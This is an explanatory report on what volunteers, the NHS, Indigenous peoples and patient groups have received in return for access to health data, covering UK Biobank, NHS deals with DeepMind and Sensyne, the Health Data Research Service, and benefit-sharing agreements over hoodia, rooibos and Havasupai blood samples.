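UK Biobank is a charity. The medical foundation Wellcome and the UK's Medical Research Council paid for much of it, and both have representatives on its board. Volunteers answered questions about their lives, gave blood and urine, and let the charity follow their health through NHS records. They gave broad consent, agreeing to health-related research in general rather than to a particular study. They also gave up their rights over the samples and accepted that they would earn nothing if the research led to a new treatment.

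Participants' consent covers researchers anywhere in the world, in universities or companies, as long as the research is in the public interest, according to the UK Biobank oversight committee's report on the sale listings (UK Biobank, 2026). An institution has to show a record of health research, describe its project and sign a non-negotiable contract. It may not sell the data or pass them on. UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011) apply the same process to companies and universities, "without preferential or exclusive access for any person".

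UK Biobank charges £6,000 for three years of access to data that include genetic markers, and £9,000 if whole genomes and body scans are added. Students and researchers in poorer countries pay £500. The top fee is less than two pence per volunteer. By contrast, deCODE would have paid about $3 a year per Icelander for an exclusive licence. If all 4,000 projects had paid £9,000, UK Biobank would have collected £36 million over 12 years, while Wellcome gave £20 million for the research platform alone.

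The public's return depends on what users send back. According to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Data Access Quick Guide UK Biobank* (2020), companies keep full rights to their inventions, but every user must return results, such as code and newly calculated measurements. These are due within six months of publishing or a year of finishing, whichever comes first. If a company used a patent to unreasonably restrict a naturally occurring gene or protein, UK Biobank could force the company to grant a licence.

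### A head start for companies that pay

UK Biobank has made an exception to equal access for data it could not afford to produce. In 2020, a group of 13 drug companies agreed to pay for measuring nearly 3,000 proteins in the blood of about 54,000 volunteers. In return, they got the results about nine months before other approved researchers. A larger group began paying in 2025 to measure up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples. Four companies made a similar deal when they helped pay to sequence every volunteer's genome. They could use the new research platform from late 2020, and other researchers got access in September 2021.

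The nine-month head start is preferential access, which the 2011 rule excluded. UK Biobank can reasonably answer that the rule protects what the volunteers gave, while the head start applies only to measurements that would not otherwise exist. Nine months is long enough to file a patent on a promising drug target, but it is short compared with the decade or more that a drug usually takes to develop, or with deCODE's 12-year licence.

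Public money can buy the same kind of data. In October 2026 Sovereign AI, a programme backed by the UK government, gave IMU Biosciences £1.57 million to profile immune cells in 80,000 of the blood samples, about £20 each. EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026) reports that the company plans to return the data for other approved researchers to use.

### Where Delphi-2M's benefits went

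Researchers at the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge and the German Cancer Research Center used this system to build Delphi-2M, the model that predicts a person's next diagnosis. They trained it on about 400,000 volunteers' records and held back about 100,000 others for testing. Each history combined diagnoses from hospitals, GPs and registries with sex, body weight, smoking and drinking. The model estimates rates for more than 1,000 diseases and can simulate up to 20 years of future health.

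On volunteers left out of its training, the model's average score was about 0.76, falling to about 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It was roughly as accurate as established tools that each predict one or a few diseases, though a standard blood sugar test predicted diabetes better. The Danish test showed that most of what the model had learned also held in another country. Nature Asia reports the researchers' warnings that the model reflects biases in its training data and that doctors should not base decisions on it without further validation.

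UK Biobank decides who gets the weights of the model trained on its volunteers' data. According to Diagnostics World News (2025), the reason is privacy, although Fitzgerald, one of the researchers, found it "difficult to imagine" that anyone could identify a volunteer from the weights. The volunteers get no money and no predictions of their own. They may benefit as patients if the NHS ever adopts such a model, but so may people who never volunteered. Unlike people whose web pages trained a chatbot, the volunteers already have a charity that is bound by the terms they signed and can refuse access to the weights.

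That protection is weaker than it looks because it rests on privacy, not on a right to share in the model. If researchers proved that a model's weights revealed nothing about anyone, the reason for keeping them with UK Biobank would no longer apply. The 2020 guide also defines results as code and calculated measurements and does not mention trained models, so a drug company could argue that its model is an invention and keep it.

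### Insurers and AI companies

In November 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had given insurance consultancies and technology firms access to its data several times since 2020. One of the firms, Lydia.ai, uses AI to produce health scores for insurers. Until early 2006 the biobank's website had promised that insurers would not get even anonymised data. UK Biobank replied that it made the promise before recruitment began, and that participants received new leaflets and forms, which allowed companies to do health research. It added that the firms never received names or addresses.

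The new leaflets did not mention insurers, though, so someone who read the website in 2005 and joined in 2007 could not have known that the promise had lapsed. Broad consent makes this kind of dispute likely, because someone has to interpret "health-related research in the public interest." Developing a tool that estimates the risk of chronic disease is health research, but the tool can also help an insurer charge sick people more.

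AI raises the same problem about purpose and adds one about privacy. Volunteers who signed in 2008 could not have foreseen generative models, but they agreed to commercial research, and a model that detects disease early fits that purpose as well as a new drug does. The oversight committee worried more about leaks. It saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on individual records to reproduce them, and asked for an urgent review. Delphi-2M is probably too small to store many full histories, but a company could train a much larger model on the same people's data.

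The funders set up the independent UK Biobank Ethics and Governance Council in 2006 to monitor the project and report on it openly. The council could have judged such questions in public, but an advisory committee inside the charity has since replaced it.

### Records for sale

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Staff found more than 160 related listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, and one advertised data on all 500,000 of them.

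Two hospitals told UK Biobank that people outside their approved projects had used a registered colleague's account and exported the data. Nobody has explained how codes issued to a project at a Beijing hospital appeared in the remaining listing. The data had no names, addresses or NHS numbers. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved. UK Biobank believes nobody bought anything, but it cannot be sure, because it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it, and its contractor did obtain an extract from one seller.

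The export was easy because of how UK Biobank had shared data. Until 2024 approved researchers could download the records. After that they had to work on an online platform, which blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers take out their own results. No one checked whether a file of "results" contained people's records. The campaigners at medConfidential had pointed this out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), published in March, before the listings came to light. UK Biobank knew too, since in 2025 it had agreed with NHS England to keep GP records off the platform until checks were in place. It was developing an automated system because it estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff.

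Older copies of the data are harder to control. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their data. Researchers have also accidentally posted records on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When *The Guardian* reported on these postings in March 2026, Collins (2026), the chief executive, replied that there had been no evidence in 14 years of anyone identifying a volunteer against their will. But a volunteer who withdraws now cannot recall a copy that an institution failed to delete.

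The volunteers' reaction was mild. By 22 May, 158 of the 425,000 people whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing, or about one in 2,700, and another 109 were undecided. Earlier, 31 people had withdrawn over the insurance story and 166 over reports that researchers in China were using the data. Many of those who complained in 2026 were angrier about learning of the listings from the news than about the listings themselves.

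*Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by the campaign group medConfidential, calls the charity's own review "neither comprehensive nor forensic", while an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised its candour and breadth. The review committee criticised the executives for being too slow to tell the board and the volunteers, which a whitewash would have left out. But its members included the chair of the committee that approves access, and its secretary was the charity's top lawyer, one of the executives it interviewed.

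At the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April, cutting off more than 28,000 researchers. It first expected to reopen in early May, then planned a phased return from September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that by 22 October an outside security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for officials' permission. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to hear about a staged reopening on 16 December. The volunteers' terms survived the crisis, but researchers lost access to the data, so UK Biobank has not yet fully shown that it can last.

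### Estonia, Finland and Tonga

Estonia's parliament passed a law in 2000 to create a national gene bank. Donors sign a broad consent and may ask to see their genetic data. Employers and insurers may not use that data to discriminate against them. A state foundation ran the project, and a company called EGeen raised the money in return for exclusive commercial rights. The plan was to recruit a million of the country's 1.4 million people.

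About 10,000 people had joined the Estonian biobank by the end of 2004. Its commercial funder, EGeen, wanted to concentrate on a few diseases that drug companies would pay to study, while the foundation running the biobank wanted to cover the whole population, so they ended the contract. Recruitment almost stopped for lack of money until 2007, when the project moved to the University of Tartu and the state began to fund it. More than 200,000 people now take part, about a fifth of Estonia's adults. The early donors' samples stayed usable because the donors had given them to the foundation rather than EGeen.

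Finland's FinnGen project, which began in 2017, relies on companies for funding but does not depend on any one of them. Thirteen drug companies joined and together paid about two-thirds of the first €59 million, and a state agency paid the rest. The project reads genetic data from samples in Finland's public biobanks and links the data to national health registers. The companies see the results first and may patent what they discover. FinnGen publishes summary results about a year later. It also returns each person's genetic data to the biobank that supplied the sample, which can share the data with other researchers.

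About 200,000 of FinnGen's 500,000 samples came from older collections, which Finnish law let hospitals and research institutes move into biobanks without donors' express consent, after notifying them and giving them a chance to object.

In November 2000 Autogen, an Australian biotechnology company, announced that Tonga's health ministry had given it exclusive rights to look for disease genes in the country's population of about 100,000. It promised research funding, royalties and free medicines for Tongans, and planned to ask each donor for consent. Churches and the Tonga Human Rights and Democracy Movement objected that nobody had consulted the public. They also argued that individual consent was not enough, because a person's genes belong in some sense to the extended family. Autogen dropped the plan without collecting any samples.

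### What kept them going

| Arrangement | Permission | Companies' access | Main funders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Broad consent | Open to all, some head starts | Public and charitable | Running since 2006, platform closed in 2026 |
| Estonia to 2004 | Broad consent | One company, exclusive | Private | Contract ended |
| Estonia since 2007 | Broad consent | No exclusive partner | Public | Running |
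| FinnGen | Consent, or opt-out for older samples | Thirteen companies, early access | Mostly companies | Running |
| Tonga | Government agreement, individual consent planned | One company, exclusive | Private | Abandoned |

Express consent made it possible to rescue Estonia's project after it nearly collapsed in 2004, because a university could take over the samples without asking 10,000 people again. Consent did not keep the project going by itself, since donors had signed the same kind of form before and after the near-collapse. It can also give a project access to data that others cannot reach. In February, UK Biobank (2026) announced that England would share coded GP records with research projects whose members had consented. NHS England would be legally liable for the data, which removed one of the GPs' reasons to refuse. A plan to ask individuals for consent did not help in Tonga,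 where opponents saw the whole community as the donor.

Exclusive rights make a biobank depend on one company's money and priorities. If a single drug company stopped using UK Biobank, other users would barely be affected. Some biobanks do survive the risk of exclusivity. deCODE's own collection of volunteers' samples was closed to rivals, but it survived the company's bankruptcy because investors wanted to buy it, and the gains went to those buyers.

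The best evidence for public money comes from Estonia, where the exclusive contract ended in 2004 but recruitment recovered only after the state began paying three years later. Cheaper gene-reading technology probably helped as well. FinnGen has run mostly on company money, so who funds a project may matter less than whether it can survive losing any one funder. Public support also gives ministers influence, which they used when they asked UK Biobank to close its platform.

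### What volunteers cannot tell us about everyone else

Only about one in 18 of the people UK Biobank invited joined, so its withdrawal rate comes from people who had already chosen to take part and leaves out those most likely to object. If patients in general opted out at the same rate after a scandal of this size, about 21,000 of England's 57 million people would do so. Nearly 1.3 million opted out in June 2021 alone, over a plan that had not yet collected any records.

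Volunteers also tend to be healthier than other people. Fry and colleagues found in 2017 that UK Biobank participants aged 70 to 74 had death rates about half those of the general population. The Danish test of Delphi-2M suggests that patterns between diseases often still hold in the wider population, but a model trained on volunteers may underestimate how often poorer and sicker people fall ill. Compulsory records do not have this problem, which is one reason researchers wanted them for Foresight.

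Some of UK Biobank's rules would work unchanged for compulsory records. A health service can refuse exclusive deals, require users to return their results, keep the weights of models trained on its data, and check every file that leaves its platform. The rule that contributors earn nothing is harder to transfer. In a letter after the review, UK Biobank's chief executive thanked participants for "a precious gift". That description is fair because they knew the terms and could have refused. Patients who needed a doctor did not give their records as a gift, so a government that lets companies profit from those records for a small fee has to justify it in some other way.

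## What has the NHS received for access to patient data?

Over the past decade, NHS hospitals have traded access to patients' records for free software, company shares, royalties and fees that cover their costs. These deals with AI companies are better documented than those of any other public health service, partly because two of the NHS deals went badly in public.

### Free software from DeepMind

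In 2015 the Royal Free, a London NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals), began sending identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind used the records to test Streams, a phone app that warned staff when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury. The app applied a standard NHS formula to the results and used no AI.

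A contract signed in 2016 gave the trust Streams for free for five years, as long as support cost DeepMind no more than £15,000 a month. The trust received no payment for the records and no share in later products. But an evaluation that DeepMind staff helped to write found that, with the app, the share of kidney injury cases missed in emergency admissions fell from 12.4% to 3.3%. The average cost of an admission fell from £11,772 to £9,761, although patients' kidneys did not recover noticeably more often.

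Google announced in August 2021, a few months before the five years were up, that it was withdrawing Streams. The Royal Free had bargained for the use of an app, so it had no product to keep or sell.

Patients got no compensation for the way the Royal Free had shared their records. The Information Commissioner's Office ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law, because patients would not have expected it to use their records this way. One patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. The Court of Appeal ended the case in December 2024, largely because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim without individual proof of harm.

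DeepMind's deal with Moorfields Eye Hospital was more careful. In 2016 the hospital agreed to share about a million eye scans with the identifying details removed. DeepMind trained a model on nearly 15,000 of them, and in 2018 the two published results showing that it matched leading specialists in deciding how urgently patients needed treatment. If the system became an approved product, Moorfields could use it for free at all 30 of its sites for an initial five years.

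No approved product seems to have followed, so the free period apparently never began. Moorfields kept the cleaned and labelled scans, which its researchers could use in other studies. In 2023 a team that included Moorfields doctors published RETFound, a model trained on 1.6 million retinal images, and released its weights for non-commercial use. The hospital probably gained more from the cleaned and labelled scans than from the promise of free software.

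### Shares in Sensyne Health

Sensyne Health, founded by the former science minister Lord Drayson, analysed patient records with AI and sold the findings to drug companies. Under what Oxford's Big Data Institute called a "unique business model", the trusts that supplied records would own shares in Sensyne and receive a royalty on its revenue. They also received annual payments towards their computer systems. According to Digital Health News, Sensyne had 16 such agreements with NHS trusts and American health systems, and its database included anonymised records of 12.9 million UK patients.

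Sensyne joined the London stock market in 2018 at 175p a share, valuing it at £225 million. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Our agreement with Arcturis* sets out one of Sensyne's last deals, signed in December 2021. The trust would receive 4,285,714 shares, up to £350,000 a year for five years and a royalty on revenue from the research. It agreed not to sell the shares for two years.

Those shares would have been worth £7.5 million at the 2018 price. But City A.M.'s *Peer-backed technology firm Sensyne Health plots FTSE departure as financial issues escalate* reported a price of 17p, which made them worth about £730,000. It also reported the board's warning that the company could not trade beyond early February 2022 without emergency cash. Cambridge could not have sold its shares before the end of 2023.

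In April 2022 lenders rescued Sensyne with £15 million of notes that they could convert into shares. Conversion would leave existing shareholders with a tiny fraction of the company, and the share price fell by as much as 89% in a day, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Labour Peer's Data Firm Drops 89% on Shareholder Wipeout* (2022). The company then left the stock market.

Becker's Hospital Review's *2 UK hospitals lost nearly $18M when AI startup collapsed* puts the loss at about $11.1 million for Oxford's university and hospital trust together, and $6.5 million for Chelsea and Westminster. Each had received shares worth around $6 million, so nearly half of Oxford's loss was an unrealised gain in the shares' value. The hospitals had also given data rather than money for the shares, and they still had the data. But they had spent staff time on it, and millions of patients' records had helped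 to build a company in which they now owned almost nothing.

The company continued under a new name, Arcturis, and kept its data agreement with Cambridge University Hospitals, so its access to patient data outlasted the main payment for it. Arcturis requests specific data, the trust decides whether to approve the request, and the trust's analysts remove identifying details before sending the data out. The trust also leaves out patients who have registered a national data opt-out, although the opt-out does not legally apply to this kind of data.

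### Fee, royalty or shares

A hypothetical deal illustrates the risk the hospitals took on. A start-up wants to train a diagnostic model on a trust's scans and offers the trust a choice of £1 million now, 2% of sales or 5% of the company. If the product succeeds, sales will total £100 million and the company will be worth £300 million. If it fails, there will be no sales and the shares will be worthless.

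| Payment | If the product succeeds | If it fails | Chance of success needed to match the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million fee | £1 million | £1 million | |
| 2% royalty | £2 million | Nothing | 50% |
| 5% stake | £15 million | Nothing | 6.7% |

On these figures the shares are the best choice on average whenever the product has more than a one in 15 (about 7%) chance of success. But if the company issues new shares to raise money and the trust's stake falls to 2.5%, success pays only £7.5 million, and the chance of success needed to justify taking the shares doubles to 13%. A start-up that was confident of success and had plenty of cash would rather pay £1 million than give away £15 million, so an offer of shares may be a sign that the company lacks confidence or cash.

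If the real chance is one in ten, the stake is worth £1.5 million on average, but nine trusts in ten get nothing after spending staff time on preparing the data. A hospital with a fixed budget can't easily take that risk. A national fund that held stakes from 20 such deals would receive £30 million on average, compared with £20 million in fees. If the deals were independent, the chance of all 20 failing would be about 12%.

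Stakes in several small technology companies would not fully spread the risk, because investors tend to abandon such companies all at once. Sensyne's deals spread it even less. Thirteen trusts had agreements with Sensyne when Cambridge signed, so they all lost together when the company collapsed.

The trust should therefore receive enough cash at the start to cover its costs, and a national body should hold any shares. This also removes a conflict of interest, since a trust that owns part of a company gains from approving that company's requests for data. Sensyne's annual payments did give the trusts some cash, and Cambridge's could have come to £1.75 million over five years.

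A royalty avoids some of these problems because it depends on sales, not the share price. But the trust has to show which sales count. A company could use the trust's scans to train one model and that model's output to train another, then claim that it owes royalties only on the first, so the contract has to cover successor models from the start.

### Where the £10 billion comes from

These deals would be easier to judge if anyone knew what the data were worth. Politicians and doctors often cite a figure of about £10 billion a year. The best-known source is a 2019 report by the accountancy firm EY, *Realising the Value of Health Care Data*, which valued a well-organised NHS dataset at up to £9.6 billion a year. About £5 billion of that was the data's value to commercial users, which EY based largely on the prices paid for companies that held patient records. The other £4.6 billion was the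 benefit to patients and the NHS from better care, lower running costs and wider economic gains.

Strain (2026), in *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty*, credits a similar figure to the Boston Consulting Group, which worked for NHSX, then the health service's technology unit. He reports "up to £10bn annually" in economic value from better care and new medicines, but gives no method. A third £10 billion figure, cited by Ghafur, Waldock and colleagues (2025) in *Building the Future of UK Health Data*, is a forecast of what new data legislation would add to the economy over ten years, an average of £1 billion a year.

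Nobody has offered the NHS £10 billion a year for access to its data. Much of that figure is the value of benefits such as shorter hospital stays, which the NHS could gain by using the data itself, without selling access. The NHS will also collect little of what drug companies earn abroad unless a contract entitles it to a share.

The prices of past deals are an unreliable guide to the value of NHS data. In 2018 Roche paid $1.9 billion for Flatiron Health, an American company with records of about two million cancer patients. At that rate, roughly $950 a patient, the records of 55 million NHS patients would cost $52 billion. Amgen's purchase of deCODE works out at about $4,000 for each Icelander who had given a sample. But both buyers also got staff, software and years of research. UK Biobank, by contrast, charges less than two pence per volunteer for access to its data.

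Wilson explains the spread by arguing that a dataset's value depends on who wants it and why. A company that mainly sells data analysis may need patient records to operate, while another merely finds them useful. The price also depends on how complete the records are, whether they can be linked to other data, how much the buyer can afford and what it would cost to get similar data elsewhere.

The last factor weakens individual hospitals' bargaining position. If a company needs records from a million patients and two regions could each supply them at a cost of £200,000 in staff time, one region can respond to the other's £1 million price by asking for £900,000. The bidding can continue until the price is barely above £200,000, however much the company expects to earn.

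### What hospitals may agree to

The government responded in 2019 with principles for local deals. Any use of NHS data must aim to improve patients' health or the running of the health service, and trusts must seek fair terms for the NHS as a whole as well as for themselves. Trusts may not sign exclusive deals over raw data, which rules out a licence like deCODE's. Local deals also must not "undermine, inhibit or impact" the NHS's ability to get the most value from its data nationally (quoted in Wilson).

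Under the principles, each trust sets its own price, and national bodies have set low prices for their own data. According to NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS) charges*, the service charges only for the work of processing requests, not for the data. A drug company and a university whose requests take the same amount of work would therefore pay about the same, whatever each could earn from the results.

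Trusts have had little help deciding what to charge for access to data. In 2025, as commercial requests were becoming more frequent and complex, a group of northern hospitals found no published guidance on what it costs to answer them. In *Commercial principles for data-enabled research and innovation partnerships in the NHS*, Olajide, Leo and colleagues (2026) set out what nine trusts learned from comparing their practice. They warn that trusts could undervalue their data, underestimate the work involved or weaken one another by charging inconsistently.

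The guidance by Olajide and colleagues covers requests ranging from counting eligible patients to developing AI. They ask trusts to include staff time, approvals and computer systems in the cost of a project. They treat value separately from cost because the NHS contributes expertise and public trust as well as data. They chose not to set prices or commercial terms, arguing that trusts differ too much.

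This should stop trusts from losing money on a deal. It does less to stop a company from playing one trust off against another, because trusts that calculate their costs in the same way can still undercut each other on anything they charge above cost. Preventing that would require a national price list or a single seller.

### One national seller

England may soon have something close to a single seller of patient data. The Health Data Research Service (HDRS), a government-owned company, will give approved researchers one place to apply for NHS data from across the UK. The government is putting in £500 million and Wellcome £100 million over five years.

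Its chair, Baroness Blackwood, and chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, explained the plan to peers in June 2026, as transcribed in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). Ivarsson said the service was meant to pay for itself by about 2030 and that its charges would cover the full cost of delivery. Blackwood said they were considering intellectual property rights, which could give the public a stake in discoveries, but had decided nothing. The board will decide, and the health department and the Treasury must agree. Lord Patel, who pressed them on charges, said he was standing in for Lord Drayson, Sensyne's founder.

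HDRS would find it hard to cover its own costs. Its initial funding averages £120 million a year, part of which is for building the service. If running it costs half as much, or £60 million a year, HDRS would need 20,000 projects at once paying UK Biobank's top fee, which works out at £3,000 a year. UK Biobank has had about 4,000 projects in its whole history. HDRS will have to charge much more, attract well-paid work such as clinical trials, or continue to rely on taxpayers.

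Ministers, drug companies and researchers want different things from the charges. Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, said in December 2025 that the country should use the service for the "benefit of the Treasury coffers" (Digital Health News' *UK should make money from NHS patient data, says health minister* (2025)). In the same week the government said it had consulted 19 commercial organisations but would leave pricing to the service's leaders (Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Data Research Service* (2025)). Ghafur and colleagues recommend tiered licence fees for commercial users, to give the NHS a steady income. The University of Liverpool's *UK's £600 Million Health Data Research Service could unlock great benefits* (2026) recommends treating data as infrastructure and putting quality before short-term income.

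The drug industry would accept published prices based on costs, with lower rates for academics and an annual subscription for regular users. In *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026), the ABPI, the industry's trade association, warns that companies can take their research to other countries if access is slow or expensive. The ABPI has an interest in low prices, and it weakens its warning by describing NHS records as a unique advantage because they can follow a patient for decades. American insurance records usually cannot do that. Its complaint about delay is stronger, since some researchers report waiting two and a half years for data, and a service that delivered in a month could probably charge more.

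The ABPI also wants some of the income to go to the hospitals and GP practices that prepare the data. They now bear the cost and get little in return, which gives them a reason to delay the work. The proposal is sound whoever makes it, and it might help win over GPs, whose records researchers want most.

For AI, the important question is what a company may take away. Ivarsson told peers that companies could train models only inside sealed research environments, and that staff would review anything before it left. She compared the service to a reading library rather than a lending one. The ABPI wants companies to be able to export data to approved environments elsewhere, for example to meet regulators' demands or study rare diseases across countries. Neither position settles who controls a finished model. If a company could leave with the model's weights after paying only the service's costs,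 the NHS would give up its strongest bargaining position.

HDRS has begun by funding research itself. In December 2026 it announced £7.2 million for eleven projects, one of which links 750,000 heart scans to patients' records (HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026)).

*A New National Purpose* (Kakkad, Mökander and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal published by the Tony Blair Institute, called for a National Data Trust controlled by the government and the NHS, with companies as minority investors. The trust would raise at least £150 million from outside and give access to anonymised data without selling it. In return, the NHS would get fees, earlier access to new treatments and lower prices for them. The proposal was modelled on the BBC, which owns a commercial company that earns money for a public service.

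Kakkad and colleagues argued that a separate company could plan for longer, carry money over from year to year and pay enough to recruit specialists. The carry-over problem is real, since Ivarsson asked peers for the same flexibility in 2026. But part of the income from patients' records would go to private investors, who would also have reason to favour profitable uses of the data. Another reason to examine the ownership plan closely is that the institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells record systems to NHS hospitals.

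The trust's promised income was also small compared with £10 billion. The proposal estimated that a unified clinical trials service could bring in more than £250 million a year, most of which would be payment for running trials. HDRS kept the idea of a single entry point and a company outside the health service, but left out the private shareholders.

### What people consider a fair return

Citizens' juries are one of the better ways to find out which terms the public would accept. A small group of ordinary people hears evidence, questions experts and discusses a problem before reaching a view. In 2019 Understanding Patient Data and NHS England commissioned a study called *Foundations of Fairness*, which Ada Lovelace Institute helped to support. It asked what makes a partnership over health data fair. Hopkins Van Mil's *What do people think about 'fair' uses of data* describes the design:

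- three round tables with 30 patient representatives
- juries in Taunton, Leeds and London with 60 members in all
- a survey of 2,095 people, representative of the UK

The jurors were willing to let companies use NHS data if the aim was to improve health. They wanted the benefits to reach the whole NHS, not just the hospital that signed the contract. In the survey, 74% thought the public should be involved in decisions about how NHS data is used, and 82% expected the NHS to publish information about its partnerships.

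The deals with DeepMind and Sensyne did poorly by these standards. Patients at the Royal Free learned from the press what their hospital had agreed with DeepMind. Sensyne gave shares to the trusts that signed, so patients in regions without a deal had no stake in any gains, even though national taxes had paid for the records. A national fund would come closer to what the jurors wanted.

Two earlier juries of 18 people each considered eight uses of health data. *Commercial use of health data* (Tully et al., 2019) found that jurors became more willing to share data with companies as they learned more. Many accepted companies making a profit as long as the public benefited, though some were suspicious of projects that only made services more efficient.

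Results like these can mislead governments about what the public accepts now. They show what people might accept after days of questioning experts, which the millions who have opted out, or might, have not done. NHS England's *National engagement on data* tries to narrow the gap between informed and current public opinion. It runs workshops around the country, holds separate sessions for groups that such exercises often miss (88 people took part in the first round), and then surveys a wider public after giving them some information.

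Ivarsson told the peers that people were largely comfortable with commercial use if it served the public good and some value came back to the health system. This is consistent with the juries' findings but leaves open how much should come back. None of these exercises produced a price, and 60 people could not reasonably be expected to find one when EY could offer only a rough estimate. The exercises are more useful on where the money should go. In the survey on profit that Understanding Patient Data cites, the largest group was comfortable as long as some of the profit returned to the health system. HDRS would break that condition if it made a surplus and the Treasury kept it.

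## What have Indigenous peoples and patient groups secured?

Several Indigenous peoples and at least one patient charity have negotiated a return through their own councils, lawyers and trustees, whereas citizens' juries can only describe a fair one. These groups are far smaller than the population of England, and they bargained mostly over plants, blood and voices. Their agreements are still the nearest thing to a test of what a group gains when someone can accept or refuse a deal on its behalf.

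### A share in a diet drug

The San, traditionally hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, ate a succulent called hoodia to hold off hunger on long journeys. In the 1930s they told a Dutch anthropologist about this use, which he published. South Africa's state research council, the CSIR, found the reference in the 1960s. In 1997 it applied to patent an appetite suppressant from the plant, and it later licensed the patent to drug developers. The CSIR did not tell the San, according to *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, an account by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

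After campaigners took up the case, the CSIR signed an agreement in March 2003 that would give the San 8% of the milestone payments the CSIR received as development advanced, and 6% of its royalties if a product went on sale. Their lawyer expected 12 million rand within three or four years. In 2005 their trust received a first payment of 500,000 rand, or about five rand (less than a US dollar) for each of 100,000 San.

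No product followed. Trials found harmful effects, and the deal came to very little, according to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*. Pfizer and Unilever, which had both worked on the drug, gave up their licences. Other firms sold hoodia capsules, and some advertised a link to the San. The San and the CSIR could do little about this because the patent covered the extracted compound, not the plant.

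Even if the drug had succeeded, the San would have received modest payments, because their 6% came out of the CSIR's royalties. If a company had sold $100 million of the drug and paid the CSIR a 5% royalty, the CSIR would have received $5 million and the San $300,000. The San got better terms in 2008 for Zembrin, a plant extract sold to relieve anxiety and stress. *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, 2019) reports that 5% of sales of the extract goes into a trust, plus 1% for use of a San logo. The San receive half of this, and the other half goes to two communities that had given the developer an important lead. On $100 million of sales, the San's half would be $3 million, ten times as much as under the hoodia terms.

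### A levy on rooibos tea

Rooibos, a herbal tea from the Cederberg mountains north of Cape Town, had been on sale for generations when the South African San Council claimed a share of the benefits in 2010. The tea companies objected that the knowledge behind it had been public for about 150 years, long before the 1992 biodiversity convention. They also said they were selling a plant, not researching one. AI developers defend training on public text in a similar way.

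The companies lost the argument because South Africa's Biodiversity Act of 2004 covers commercial use of native plants that draws on traditional knowledge, however old. They also needed permission to operate. Government-commissioned research urged them to negotiate or risk losing it, according to *SA's small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough* (Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives, 2025).

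The talks took nine years. The San Council had one or two paid staff, and its lawyer did most of the work for free. He also co-wrote Schroeder and colleagues' paper, which praises the result. The San also invited the Khoi, traditionally herders with their own claim to the knowledge, to join. The two peoples agreed early to divide any money equally, partly because they knew that a plant research project with Maya communities in Mexico had collapsed over who could speak for the communities.

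Under the 2019 agreement, rooibos processors pay a levy of 1.5% of the price they pay farmers for the raw leaf. Only ten processors pay it, and nobody has to work out how much San or Khoi knowledge contributed to a particular product. The environment ministry collects the levy and passes it to a San trust and a Khoi trust. The first payment was just over 12.2 million rand, and each trust received 6,138,961.25 rand, according to the South African Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities a milestone*.

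The trusts received their payments, but passing the money on to people proved harder. Geographical magazine reported that two more payments of similar size had arrived, but that five years after the signing the money was still in bank accounts. The trustees wanted communities to propose lasting projects, and one of the negotiators told Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, that they were discouraging demands for cash. Many descendants do not know their ancestry because the apartheid government registered them as "Coloured". Farmer's Weekly's *Khoi and San communities to earn over R12 million from rooibos* quotes a complaint that people were accusing one another of theft before any money arrived. One Khoi trustee told Geographical that most people thought 1.5% was too low.

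Wynberg and colleagues put the levy at about $700,000 a year and say that small-scale farmers receive 5% of the benefits, or roughly $35,000. These farmers, many of them descended from the San and Khoi, also help pay the levy because they sell rooibos. Some do not accept the authority of the councils that signed, and others do not think of themselves as Khoi or San.

Schroeder and colleagues answer that from 2013 the Khoi delegation included elected representatives of the farmers. Both accounts can be true, since a place in another group's delegation gives less influence than a separate seat. The UN's Cali Fund, which reserves at least half its money for Indigenous peoples and local communities, will also have to decide who represents them.

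South Africa has since extended the model to buchu, a fragrant shrub, and honeybush, another tea. *Identity, equity, clarity — and a cup of tea* (Trapido, October 2026) called for greater transparency in all three arrangements.

### Blood samples from the Grand Canyon

The Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, did not negotiate in advance. Around 1990, researchers from Arizona State University collected hundreds of blood samples from them for research on diabetes, a disease the tribe wanted to understand. In 2003 members learned that scientists had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*. They sued the following year. Therese Markow, who had collected the samples, denied wrongdoing.

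The Havasupai believe that their people began in the Grand Canyon, and research on ancient migration using their blood samples cast doubt on that belief. Removing names from the samples would not have prevented the harm, because it affected every member, including those who never gave blood.

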